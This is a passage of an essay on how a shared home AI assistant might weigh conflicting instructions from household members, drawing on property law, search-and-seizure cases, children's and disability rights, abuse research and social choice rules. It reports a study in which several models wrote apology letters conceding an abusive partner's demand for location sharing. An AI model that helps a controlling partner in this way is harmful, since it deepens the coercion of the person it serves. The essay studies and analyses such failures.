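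Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then chose the least restrictive settings, because they trusted one another and wanted to be able to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere. Only one household, made up of three roommates, kept its restrictions on devices. Each roommate could control the light in her own bedroom but not the lights in the others' bedrooms. None of them tried to control another's light, but one found the rule "comforting".

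In another household, a woman gave her husband the app's child role because he had accidentally connected some devices several times. His mistakes gave her a practical reason to stop him from reconfiguring the system, but they would not have justified choosing his bedtime or the temperature of his study.

These households had volunteered for a smart-home study, and they generally got on well. Their experience suggests that trust can make formal permissions unnecessary, but it shows little about what happens when people stop trusting each other. Zeng and Roesner deliberately excluded abusive households, where one person can use control of the devices to harass another.

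*You Can't Just Automate It* describes family arguments closer to the thermostat dispute. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 23 parents and 23 children about energy use. Fathers more often set up the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it when it didn't suit somebody. Ten fathers had put their children's air conditioning on a schedule. In one of these families, the daughter fell asleep at a different time each night, so her mother had to wait and start the shut-off timer by hand. When the mother forgot, her husband messaged her the next morning that the air conditioner was still running.

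The same couple disagreed about hot water. He limited the heater to 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water and then cool it again. She found this cold and raised it to 50°C in winter, but he turned it back down, which she sometimes discovered only after undressing. Although both of them could reach the control, his preference became the default, and she eventually gave in and got used to changing the temperature before each shower.

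Installers have a reasonable claim to some authority because they usually have to fix things too. In Song and colleagues' study, people who split the cost of an account expected equal access but left its owner to collect the money and deal with problems. After a hacker got into one account, its owner cancelled the subscription. A person who does this work should have the authority to reset passwords and disconnect a faulty device, in order to keep the system working for everyone, including those who want hotter water.

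### From excluding to directing

The legal scholar Thomas Merrill argued in 1998 that the right to exclude others is the essential feature of property. If the housemate bought the heating assistant, she can refuse to lend it, take it with her when she moves out, and stop a guest from changing its settings. An assistant that let the guest sell her data or reprogram her device would be helping him misuse her property.

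Ownership may seem to give her more than this. In his essay *Ownership* (1961), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré included among an owner's usual rights the right to manage a thing, meaning to decide how it is used and by whom. On this view, she may decide that her thermostat will never go above 18°C.

But the thermostat controls the heating in rooms that her housemate also rents. Her right to manage the device doesn't extend to those rooms, just as owning the only stereo wouldn't entitle her to choose what he listens to in his bedroom. If they can't agree on how to use the thermostat, she can take it down and he can buy another. Ownership alone doesn't justify keeping it on the wall as the only control for the heating and forbidding him to use it.

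An owner's right to exclude people is hard to separate from a power to direct them. The philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that a legal right over things also gives their owner power over people who need them. An owner can say "use it my way or not at all", and someone who has no alternative will have to obey. If the second housemate cannot afford another thermostat, the owner's offer to remove hers would not leave him much freer.

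Cohen's argument shows that the distinction protects people only when they can manage without the owner's property. When they can't, the law often limits what the owner may do. A lease, for example, generally gives tenants possession of their home, so the landlord cannot walk in whenever he likes. He still owns the boiler and has to keep it working, so he can insist that a qualified engineer repairs it. He may also set a minimum temperature when a hard frost threatens the pipes, but on an ordinary evening the family decides whether to heat the home to 19°C or 22°C.

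A homeowner who rents out a spare room has a stronger case. She could tell a prospective lodger that the heating goes off at eleven, and he could agree or look elsewhere. If he moves in, the assistant has good reason to follow her rule because he agreed to it. If she makes the rule after he moves in, the assistant doesn't have that reason, even though she still owns the house.

### One occupant says yes and another says no

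In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a person can consent to a warrantless police search of a place, such as a shared home, over which they have "common authority". This authority comes from using the place jointly with others, and owning a share of the property isn't enough.

In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), Janet Randolph told police officers that her husband Scott used cocaine. They asked him for permission to search the house, and he refused. They then asked her, and she agreed and took an officer to a bedroom, where he found a drinking straw with traces of powder on it. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the search was unlawful with respect to Scott, because he was present and had refused.

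Justice David Souter's majority opinion relied on ordinary social expectations. A visitor would not normally feel free to enter if one occupant invited him in while another stood there telling him to keep out. Souter thought that people who share a home have no recognised ranking unless they belong to a hierarchy, such as parent and child or soldiers of different grades in a barracks. Neither spouse could therefore overrule the other.

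*Fernandez v. California* (2014) limited an occupant's power to block a police search by objecting. The objection counts only while the occupant is present, provided that the police had reasonable grounds if they removed him. Police investigating a robbery had knocked at a Los Angeles flat, and Roxanne Rojas answered with signs of a recent beating. Walter Fernandez came to the door and refused to let them in. The officers arrested him on suspicion of assaulting her and took him away. About an hour later, an officer returned, Rojas agreed to a search, and police found a shotgun. The Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three.

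These cases govern what the police may do and don't settle disputes between housemates. They are still a sensible model for deciding whether to let outsiders into a home, now that a shared assistant can do so electronically. Suppose the mother asks the assistant to send a week of kitchen recordings to an insurance company, and the grandmother objects. The recordings show both of them and can stay where they are while the two discuss it. The assistant should therefore treat the grandmother's refusal as a veto, even if the mother pays for the camera.

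A veto works less well for the heating than for a search. If one occupant refuses a search, nothing changes. But if one housemate refuses 22°C and the other refuses 18°C, the flat must still have some temperature, and defaulting to the current setting would reward whoever set it first.

The requirement that an objector be present also suits a police search better than it suits an assistant. Chief Justice John Roberts complained in his dissent in *Randolph* that the rule protected an occupant standing at the door but not one asleep in the next room. A police officer may have no way of knowing what the sleeper would say, but an assistant can record the grandmother's objection on Monday and apply it on Wednesday while she is at the doctor's.

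Such an objection shouldn't last forever. In *Fernandez*, Justice Samuel Alito worried that a man serving a long prison sentence could go on preventing his wife from admitting the police to her own home. He thought denying Rojas the right to let the police in would disrespect her independence. A stored objection could reasonably lapse when the person who made it moves out, but an administrator should not be able to cancel it by removing that person from the app while they still live there.

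### Paying for somebody else's lawyer

A payer's claim differs from an owner's because a payer may not own what she pays for. Parents, employers and insurers often pay for someone else's legal help, so lawyers have clear rules about such payments. US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 1.8(f), a lawyer may accept a third party's money only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's independent judgement or relationship with the client, and the client's information stays confidential. Rule 5.4(c) forbids a lawyer to let someone who pays for another person's legal services direct the lawyer's professional judgement in providing them.

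The official commentary explains that payers often have interests of their own, such as spending less or finding out how the case is going. For example, in *Wood v. Georgia* (1981), employees of an adult cinema and bookshop faced imprisonment for not paying fines that their employer had promised to cover. The employer was also paying their lawyer, who argued that the large fines were unconstitutional instead of asking the court to reduce them. The Supreme Court suspected that the employer had wanted a test case and sent the matter back for a hearing on the lawyer's possible conflict of interest.

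By analogy, paying for the subscription would not entitle the mother to see what the grandmother has asked about her health, or to tell the assistant to play down a medicine's side effects. The grandmother should also know who is paying, as a lawyer's client must, so that she can decide what to tell the assistant.

However, a lawyer's client usually has her own case, while the mother and grandmother share a home and a heating bill. If the mother pays for the gas as well as the subscription, each extra degree costs her money, so she has a legitimate say over how much is spent on heating, but not over every use of it. She could set a monthly heating budget that is enough to keep everyone well, and the grandmother could choose a warm bedroom at night and a cooler one in the afternoon.

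Paying in advance gives someone an even weaker claim. If one of five friends pays the deposit on their trip and the other four will repay him, he has made them a short loan, which entitles him only to get the money back on time.

### Votes by share and votes by member

Companies often give more votes to people who invest more money. Under the usual rule of one vote per share, someone with 60% of the shares can outvote everyone else. This makes sense if shareholders mainly want a return on their investment, because the person with the most shares has the most to gain or lose. But shareholders generally elect directors and vote on major changes rather than direct employees, so owning 60% of a supermarket chain does not entitle someone to tell a cashier whom to serve first.

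Cooperatives separate voting power from money. Under the principles the International Cooperative Alliance adopted in 1995, members of a primary cooperative (one made up of individuals) have equal votes however much they have invested. A consumer cooperative can pay larger dividends to members who buy more from it without giving them more votes.

The difference may depend on whether the investors are also the customers. Many early American companies limited the votes of large shareholders. *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights* (Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, 2014) argues that this protected local merchants and farmers, who bought shares in a canal, road or bank because they needed to use it. With one vote per share, a dominant shareholder could have run the business for his own benefit and overcharged the rest.

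People who share an assistant are in a similar position, since they want to use it, not profit from it. Suppose three housemates pay €12, €5 and €3 towards a €20 monthly subscription. If votes were proportional to payments, the first would have 60% of them and would win every dispute, whether about the heating or the music, even though the other two paid €8 a month between them.

Equal votes would let the other two housemates choose a €40 plan and keep the same proportions, which would raise the first housemate's share from €12 to €24. She needs a veto over increases in what she pays. With that veto, all three can vote as equals on how to use the plan.

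Song and colleagues found that people who split costs already tend to think this way. One man who paid a quarter of the price thought he had a quarter of the autonomy over the account, and that the device he watched on was his own business. In accounts with a single payer, the owner was more clearly in charge. One such owner said he "should not be inconvenienced" because he had given the others access.

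### What payers get for their money

For the family in the rented flat, the decisions could fall to different people:

| Decision | Who should usually make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to replace or rewire the thermostat | The landlord | He owns it and must keep the heating working |
| Which plan to buy, how much to spend and when to cancel | The mother | She pays |
| How to fix faults and recover passwords | The grandson, on the family's behalf | He runs the account |
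| How warm to keep the grandmother's room | The grandmother, within the heating budget | She lives in it |

Control over features is harder to assign. A mother might buy a plan without image generation because she doesn't think it's worth the extra cost. Nobody in the family gets the feature, and she is only choosing what to buy. But if she pays for heating control and switches it off for everyone else, she is using a setting to direct them. A restriction is easier to justify as a payer's decision if it saves money or also applies to the payer.

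One objection is that people will not pay for an assistant they cannot direct. If the assistant keeps the grandmother's questions private and lets her choose a warmer room, the mother may decide not to pay for it, and then the grandmother will have no assistant.

Some payers would probably stop paying. But many people already pay for things that others use as they like. In Song and colleagues' survey of 160 people, about 42% of those sharing an account described casual sharing, in which the account owner typically paid for family or friends. One owner explained that the more his family saved, the more he saved. Sharing a streaming account is easy because people can watch different films on their own profiles, whereas a family can't keep one living room at two temperatures. The mother would still control the price and could use the assistant herself, so she would get something for her money.

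Because the payer can cancel the subscription, she could threaten to do so unless the grandmother accepts 19°C, and so direct the grandmother after all. This is the difficulty that Cohen identified. An assistant cannot make the payer keep paying, and it would be unfair to expect that. But it can refuse to treat the threat as an instruction about the temperature, and the company that sells it can give the other occupants notice before the service stops, so they have time to find another payer.

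Taking over the payments should also be simple. In the Google Home app, Members cannot link a subscription to the home, so if the grandmother wanted to pay for the service herself, the grandson would first have to make her an Admin. That would also let her see the camera history and remove her daughter. A separate permission to pay would let her keep the assistant running without giving her power over the rest of the family.

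## How to protect children and other vulnerable users

If the grandmother could pay for the assistant herself, she would no longer have to worry about her daughter cancelling it. But she may still depend on her daughter to work the app, collect her medicine and help her stay in the flat. The assistant could therefore give her instructions extra weight, so that her request for 22°C counts for more than her daughter's for 19°C. It could instead set a protective limit, keeping her bedroom above a safe temperature whoever asks for less. Or it could give her a veto over actions aimed at her, such as sending recordings of her bedroom to her daughter's phone.

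People often defend all of these protections by pointing out that someone is vulnerable, but giving extra weight to a vulnerable user's instructions is usually the least useful of them. It can be dangerous for a woman whose abusive partner tells her what to ask for, because the assistant would be giving that extra weight to her partner's wishes.

### Why dependence creates duties

Parents, doctors and friends have special duties to particular people. A common explanation is that they took on these duties voluntarily, as when a doctor accepts a patient. But the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, argued that the duties come from the other person's vulnerability. On this view, a hiker who finds an injured stranger on an empty path would have a duty to help him because he depends on her, even though she has promised him nothing.

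In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, published the same year, Goodin argued that such duties come before any bargain and limit what the parties may agree to. On this view, the daughter could not excuse a freezing bedroom by pointing out that her mother had agreed to let her run the heating.

Goodin's principle is about protecting people's interests, which is different from doing what they say. Suppose the grandmother tells the assistant to send her savings to a caller who claims to be from her bank. Her dependence on the assistant is a reason for it to check the caller's story before obeying her.

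Goodin also wrote that dependence allows exploitation when the relationship is unequal, the weaker person needs something only the stronger one can provide, and the stronger person can withhold it at will. Heating that only the daughter can control meets all these conditions. An assistant cannot make the grandmother need less heat, but a minimum temperature would stop her daughter from withholding the heat she needs most.

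Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, even if he is kind and never does so. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim to end oppressive relationships, not just to distribute goods more evenly. Technology can make domination harder to escape. A husband can use a shared assistant to enforce his thermostat setting all day, whereas his wife could turn an old dial back when he left home.

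This is a good argument for taking arbitrary power away from the husband, but not for giving it to someone else. If the grandmother's instructions always took priority over her daughter's, the daughter would depend on her mother's goodwill in her own home while still doing most of the caring.

The argument also doesn't require equal authority in every relationship. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), the legal scholar Martha Fineman describes the relationships between parent and child and between employer and employee as inherently, and even desirably, unequal. The law therefore gives the two sides different responsibilities. A father may need authority over his daughter to keep her safe, and that authority should shrink as she needs less protection.

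### A teenager and her father

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives every child who can form views the right to express them on matters that affect her. Adults must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

The Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General Comment No. 12* (2009) explains that, under the article, age alone does not determine how much a child's views count. Maturity is her ability to understand a particular matter and its consequences, so she may be mature enough to decide about one thing and not another. Adults should also tell her how they took her views into account.

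"Due weight" has no fixed value and doesn't increase with vulnerability. A six-year-old is more vulnerable than a 15-year-old, but her views about bedtime usually count for less. Article 12 therefore supports listening to children, but not giving extra weight to the most helpless. If a father tells the assistant to stop answering his 15-year-old daughter after nine, it could ask for her view, pass it on to him and tell her his reason, but he would still decide.

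English law sometimes lets the child decide. In 1980, the government told doctors that in exceptional cases they could give girls under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without their parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, challenged this guidance in court, and in 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind about the matter.

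Lawyers call a child's ability to consent to her own medical treatment Gillick competence. A 14-year-old might be competent to consent to a vaccination but not to a complicated operation. If she is competent to consent to the vaccination, she has authority over that decision, so her parents cannot outvote her.

A young person can have a right to accept medical help without having an absolute right to refuse it. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal authorised doctors to treat a 16-year-old girl with anorexia, although she had refused to move to a specialist unit. Similarly, a 15-year-old could be entitled to ask an assistant about contraception in private, but not to stop it from seeking help when her life is in danger.

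A doctor can judge a child's competence by asking her what she understands, but an assistant in a shared chat may not know which family member is typing. It would be safer for an operator to decide in advance which subjects stay private at each age than for the model to judge a child's maturity from a few messages.

OpenAI's controls divide authority roughly along these lines. The parental controls it introduced in September 2025 let parents set quiet hours and restrict features, but not read their teenager's conversations. OpenAI said it would notify parents if it detected signs of serious danger. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for 13- to 17-year-olds. *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT* (Keverenge, 2026) describes stronger default protections, more focus on learning, and "limited safety alerts" for parents.

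This arrangement depends on the alerts, because a father who cannot read the conversations gets no other warning from the product. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports a test with more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but the institute still rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

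The accounts were new, so the test may not show how well alerts work for a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months. Still, a broken alert may be worse than none, because a father who expects a warning may stop asking his daughter how she is.

A father could try to protect his 15-year-old daughter by reading everything she writes to the assistant. That might catch a crisis, but it might also stop her from asking for help. One person interviewed for *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), a study of home cameras, preferred the way his parents used to ring the landline when they were out, because they could check on him without watching him all the time. By the same reasoning, the daughter should normally have a veto over her father reading her private conversations, except when there is serious danger, though a six-year-old shouldn't have that veto.

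### An older woman and her carer

An adult has the right to decide without first proving that she is mature. Under Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must provide the support disabled people may need to use it.

In supported decision-making, a helper explains the options, reminds the person what she has said before, or tells other people what she wants, but the person decides. In substitute decision-making, a guardian decides for her. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace guardianship with support. If serious efforts to find out what a person wants fail, the committee wants others to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own view of her best interests.

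Some countries still allow substitute decision-making. Canada reserved the right to keep it when ratifying the convention, and England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others decide in the best interests of someone who cannot make a decision. But the act requires them to presume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision alone doesn't show that the adult lacks it.

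Suppose the grandmother has mild dementia and tells the assistant to turn off the heating on a January evening. The assistant could tell her that the night will be freezing, remind her that she was cold last time, and offer to turn the heating down instead. If she chose her daughter as a supporter, it could also invite the daughter into the conversation. The assistant can do all this without treating an instruction from the daughter as if it came from the grandmother.

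Now suppose the grandmother's daughter wants a camera in her mother's bedroom in case she falls. The grandmother should be able to veto it, because it would film her and the family could use something less intrusive, such as an alarm button. If she refuses the camera, she might fall where she cannot reach the button. But adults often accept such risks for the sake of privacy, and she should be free to do the same at her age.

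*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) notes that relatives commit most elder abuse, yet people use the threat of abuse by nursing-home workers to justify cameras that relatives can watch. An assistant should therefore be wary of treating a relative as the protector and the paid carer as the threat. The disability convention also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. For example, a daughter who pays the gas bill might unduly influence her mother's choice of temperature.

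Protection can make someone more dependent. *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (2012), by the philosophers Wendy Rogers, Catriona Mackenzie and Susan Dodds, counts this as a form of "pathogenic vulnerability". If the assistant labelled the grandmother vulnerable and sent all her requests to her daughter for approval, the grandmother would need permission for things she used to do alone.

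A protective limit can be paternalistic. If no one may set the grandmother's bedroom below 18°C, she cannot sleep in a cooler room when she wants to. Letting her waive the limit would restore that choice, but her daughter would then have a reason to pressure her to waive it. A low minimum reduces the problem because few people would want to go below it.

### A woman who lives with her abuser

Someone who controls a household's devices can use them to frighten or exhaust another person. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*, interviewed three survivors of abuse by a partner and 17 advocates for survivors, such as case managers and lawyers. The interviews covered 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. Some abusers watched their partners through cameras the couple had bought for ordinary reasons. Others disturbed their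 partners by changing the lights or the temperature. In one case, flickering lights kept a survivor awake and changes to the heating raised her energy bill.

Stephenson and colleagues also identified 21 barriers to finding or stopping the abuse. For instance, many devices did not show who had changed a setting, so a woman might be certain that her partner had altered the thermostat but have no proof. Stopping the abuse was almost impossible for survivors who still lived with the abuser. The study relied mainly on second-hand accounts, and its sample was small and consisted mostly of white women in the American Midwest. It is useful evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but not of how common they are.

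Access to ordinary accounts seems to be a bigger problem than specialised spying equipment. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a survey of 175 professionals at German women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had experienced abuse involving technology. Most often, the abuser had got into the woman's accounts or used her phone. Professionals especially interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond, but according to the survey's report, the figures probably understate the problem.

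Giving this woman's instructions extra weight may not protect her, because her partner may have told her what to ask for or may be typing from her account. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) studies how models respond when a woman's own request contains her partner's demand. In its script, a woman has refused to let her boyfriend see her location at all times. She asks the model to write him an apology that accepts all the blame and promises to share her location.

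The researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always declined to write the letter. The other five models wrote it in 30% of English replies, 64% of Hindi replies and 80% of Chinese replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined in 84% of English replies but only 2% of Chinese replies.

Of the letters the five models wrote, 67% came in replies that also described the boyfriend's behaviour as control, manipulation or something similar. The woman might learn from such a reply, but her boyfriend would still read in the letter that she had agreed.

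Refusing her request could be called paternalistic, because she knows her boyfriend and may think an apology is the safest way to get through the evening. Chang and colleagues respond that a trained advocate would help her think about the request and leave the decision to her. They also counted a reply as a refusal if it offered a letter that kept her boundary, so a model could pass and still give her something to send. However, they tested scripted messages and did not follow real women, so their results don't show whether refusing makes women safer.

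The study also shows how a controlling person might benefit from seeming weak. The five models declined 67% of the time when the boyfriend said he wanted to protect the woman, compared with 45% when he gave love as his only reason. The rate was also 45% when a former girlfriend had cheated on him, so this excuse prompted no more caution than love alone. In a shared conversation, he could tell that story himself, and an assistant that gave extra weight to whoever seemed more hurt might side with him.

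A veto over location sharing fits the woman's situation better, since she wants to stop something her partner is doing to her. But he may notice when she uses it. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) points out that abusers often have access to shared devices and accounts, including a partner's phone, and that survivors need to communicate undetected. If the assistant gave her a special status, the change could reveal that she had asked for help.

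Ordinary security advice can also be risky. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports 19 cases where models recommended securing the Wi-Fi even though the abuser clearly lived with the victim. He might still have access afterwards, or the change might provoke him. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* advises readers to plan for their safety before changing or removing anything. An assistant that suspects abuse should therefore not automatically remove a partner's access. It can suggest a specialist service if the victim is writing somewhere private, and it should keep the conversation out of the household's shared history.

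### Nannies and their employers' cameras

People who work in someone else's home are often bystanders to the assistant and the devices it controls. For *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes*, Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States, 22 of whom had worked in homes with indoor cameras switched on. Very few felt able to set conditions on how their employers used the cameras, and none had actively helped choose the settings. One said her employers had used footage as an excuse to fire her.

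Several nannies also saw benefits in cameras. If a child fell, for example, a recording could prove that the nanny had not hurt the child. One nanny understood why parents wanted cameras because, alone with their child, she had "all the power". A nanny can be vulnerable to her employer while the child is vulnerable to her, so an assistant that sorted people into weak and strong would have trouble classifying her.

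In *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025) compared the same nannies' views with those of 16 parents who employed nannies. The nannies often hesitated to ask about cameras, while the parents assumed the nannies didn't care. An assistant that treated silence as consent would make the same mistake. Bernd and colleagues suggest prompts that encourage the owner to involve the worker when setting up a camera, and a guide to help them discuss where it is, who will watch and how long recordings will last.

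AI gives employers more information to judge workers by. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. Some worried that employers would use alerts about a crying baby to measure how quickly they responded. One worker found her predecessor's name stored in a smart speaker and wondered what it would store about her. Some employers asked workers to check what children had asked the assistant, and one worker felt this intruded on her privacy and the child's.

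A veto might not help these workers much, because several feared losing their job or endangering their visa if they objected to surveillance. A protective limit doesn't require them to object. For example, the assistant could refuse to record in a live-in nanny's bedroom and delete her voice history when she leaves, without waiting for her to ask.

### The same safeguards for everyone

An assistant that tries to identify vulnerable people will make mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 households include an abusive partner, and that the assistant recognises 90% of them but wrongly suspects 5% of the others. It would flag 18 abusive households and 49 others, so about 73% of its suspicions would be wrong. It would also miss two households where someone needed help.

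Age is easier to define than abuse, but a company may still have to guess a user's age. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to try to enrol all young users automatically. Automatic enrolment may restrict some adults and miss some teenagers, particularly when a family shares one account.

Giving every co-user the same safeguards avoids much of this guessing. Users gain nothing by pretending to be weak, and a woman can stop sharing her location without revealing that the assistant has classed her as a victim. The under-18 setting in ChatGPT's group chats applied to everyone in the group, but it still depended on knowing someone's age.

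Uniform safeguards have costs of their own:

| Safeguard for every co-user | Who might benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No one can set an occupied bedroom below 18°C | The grandmother | Higher bills, and no cooler room for people who like one |
| No one can read another person's private conversations | The teenager and the abused partner | Parents cannot check on a small child |
| Anyone can stop sharing their own location | The abused partner | A family may be unable to find a confused relative |
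| Everyone can see who changed a shared setting | A woman whose partner denies changing the heating | An abuser can see what his partner has changed |
| The assistant deletes people's data when they leave | The nanny | She may lose a recording that would have cleared her |

The record of changes is the hardest to get right because it could give a survivor the proof that many of the devices in Stephenson and colleagues' study did not provide, but it could also alert her abuser. Limiting the record to shared settings, such as the thermostat, would reduce this danger. It should never list what people asked the assistant or whether they contacted a support service.

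A single minimum temperature may also not suit every household. In its 2018 housing guidelines, the World Health Organization treats 18°C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons, but says that older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need a higher one. A minimum of 18°C might leave the grandmother too cold, while 21°C would waste gas in a flat of healthy students. Letting each person set a higher minimum for their own bedroom, within the household's budget, would help the grandmother without requiring the assistant to know her age or diagnosis.

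Small children also need someone who can supervise them. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. He criticises age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans as ineffective approaches borrowed from social media, and warns against cutting children off from useful tools. A parent could open a child's account and state the child's age, so the assistant would not have to guess it. The child could then have more privacy as she grew up.

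If an app lets one adult give another the child role, as Zeng and Roesner's did, an abusive account holder could register his partner as a child to supervise her. An adult in that role should be able to leave it without the account holder's approval. To stop a 12-year-old from doing the same, the company would have to check people's ages, at least when they ask to leave.

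## Formal rules for weighing clashing instructions

Safeguards like these rule out some of an assistant's options but usually leave several. Choosing among the rest is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences or votes into one decision. The theory shows how a given weight affects the outcome and how people could exploit the rule used to combine their preferences, but it doesn't settle how much weight an owner or a tenant deserves.

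Suppose Ana owns a flat and lives there with Ben, her tenant, and Cleo, her mother. Their assistant can heat the flat to 18, 20 or 22°C overnight, and each person has rated each temperature from 0 to 10.

| | 18°C | 20°C | 22°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Cleo | 0 | 6 | 10 |

### The weighted sum and other rules

Under the weighted sum that Yang and colleagues use, the assistant chooses the action *a* from the set *F* that maximises

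Σ wᵢUᵢ(a).

Here *F* is the set of permitted actions, and Σ means adding up each person's weight wᵢ times Uᵢ(a), the value of action *a* to them.

If everyone has a weight of 1, the totals for 18, 20 and 22°C are 10, 19 and 20, so the assistant chooses 22°C. If Ana's weight is *w* and everyone else's stays at 1, the totals are 10*w*, 6*w* + 13 and 20. The assistant switches to 20°C once *w* exceeds 7/6 and to 18°C once it exceeds 3.25. An operator could therefore raise her weight from 1.2 to 3.2 and the flat would stay at 20°C.

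Other rules use the same ratings differently:

| Rule | 18°C | 20°C | 22°C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 19 | 20 | 22°C |
| Sum with a weight of 1.5 for Ana | 15 | 22 | 20 | 20°C |
| Sum with a weight of 4 for Ana | 40 | 37 | 20 | 18°C |
| Majority vote (first choices) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 22°C |
| Precedence for Ana (her rating) | 10 | 6 | 0 | 18°C |
| Nash product | 0 | 252 | 0 | 20°C |
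| Lowest individual rating | 0 | 6 | 0 | 20°C |

A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. Ben and Cleo would win even if they barely preferred 22°C to 20°C and Ana couldn't sleep at 22°C. Precedence ignores this too, since Ana would get 18°C even if she hardly cared.

The Nash product, from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies people's ratings of an option instead of adding them. A rating of zero makes the product zero, so the rule avoids options that leave somebody with nothing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the first option has the higher product because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

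A protective limit changes *F* instead of the weights. If no option may leave Cleo with a rating below 5, the assistant removes 18°C before adding up the weighted ratings. Even with a weight of 1,000, Ana could then get nothing colder than 20°C. Giving Cleo extra weight is less dependable because the amount needed rises with Ana's weight. To prevent 18°C, Cleo needs a weight of more than 1.5 when Ana's is 4 and more than 5.5 when Ana's is 10.

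### What the ratings mean

Economists often define ratings like these through gambles. Ana's 6 means she would be equally happy with 20°C for certain or with a 60% chance of 18°C and a 40% chance of 22°C. This makes her ratings comparable with one another, but it doesn't show that her 10 represents as much comfort as Ben's 10.

If Ana doubled all her ratings, to 20, 12 and 0, she would still accept the same gambles. But the totals with equal weights would become 20, 25 and 20, and the assistant would choose 20°C instead of 22°C. Doubling her ratings has the same effect as doubling her weight, so "equal weights" means little until someone decides how to compare people's scales. One option is to put everyone on a scale from 0 to 10, but this may be unfair to Cleo if 18°C endangers her health while 22°C merely annoys Ana.

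The Nash product avoids this problem. Doubling Ana's ratings doubles the product for every option, so 20°C still wins. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) counts this as an advantage over the sum, which it describes as vulnerable to people who simply name higher numbers.

In an ordinary chat, people rarely give ratings, so the assistant may know only that Ben and Cleo both prefer 22°C to 20°C and 20°C to 18°C. With those same rankings, 20°C wins the equally weighted sum by 24 to 20 if each of them would rate it at 9, but loses by 10 to 20 if each would rate it at 2.

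Halpern and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in training models on human feedback. With only one comparison per person, a population that hardly cares looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish them, under mild conditions. The assistant could ask Ben whether he would rather have 20°C for certain or a coin toss between 18°C and 22°C. If he chose 20°C, his rating of it would be at least 5.

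### Votes and voting power

Someone with twice the voting weight doesn't necessarily have twice the influence. In the 1960s, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by counting the winning combinations of voters that would lose without that person.

Suppose Ana has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Cleo has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. It passes if Ana and Ben support it, if Ana and Cleo do, or if all three do. Ana's support is essential in all three combinations, Ben's only in the first, and Cleo's only in the second. Ana therefore has three of the five essential positions, or 60% of the power. Ben and Cleo have 20% each, even though Ben has 49 times as many votes as Cleo.

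The same calculation applies to the team in which the manager has three votes and four engineers have one each. She has 43% of the votes. If a simple majority decides, she is essential in 14 combinations and each engineer is essential in two, so she has 14/22, or about 64%, of the power.

Banzhaf's measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but in the flat, Ben and Cleo usually both want more heat, so they will often vote together. The measure is good for checking a set of voting weights before anyone knows what the disputes will be about, but it doesn't predict who will win them.

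### Three theorems and unequal weights

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible set of votes.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
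- Positive responsiveness: extra support never hurts an option, and it breaks a tie in that option's favour.

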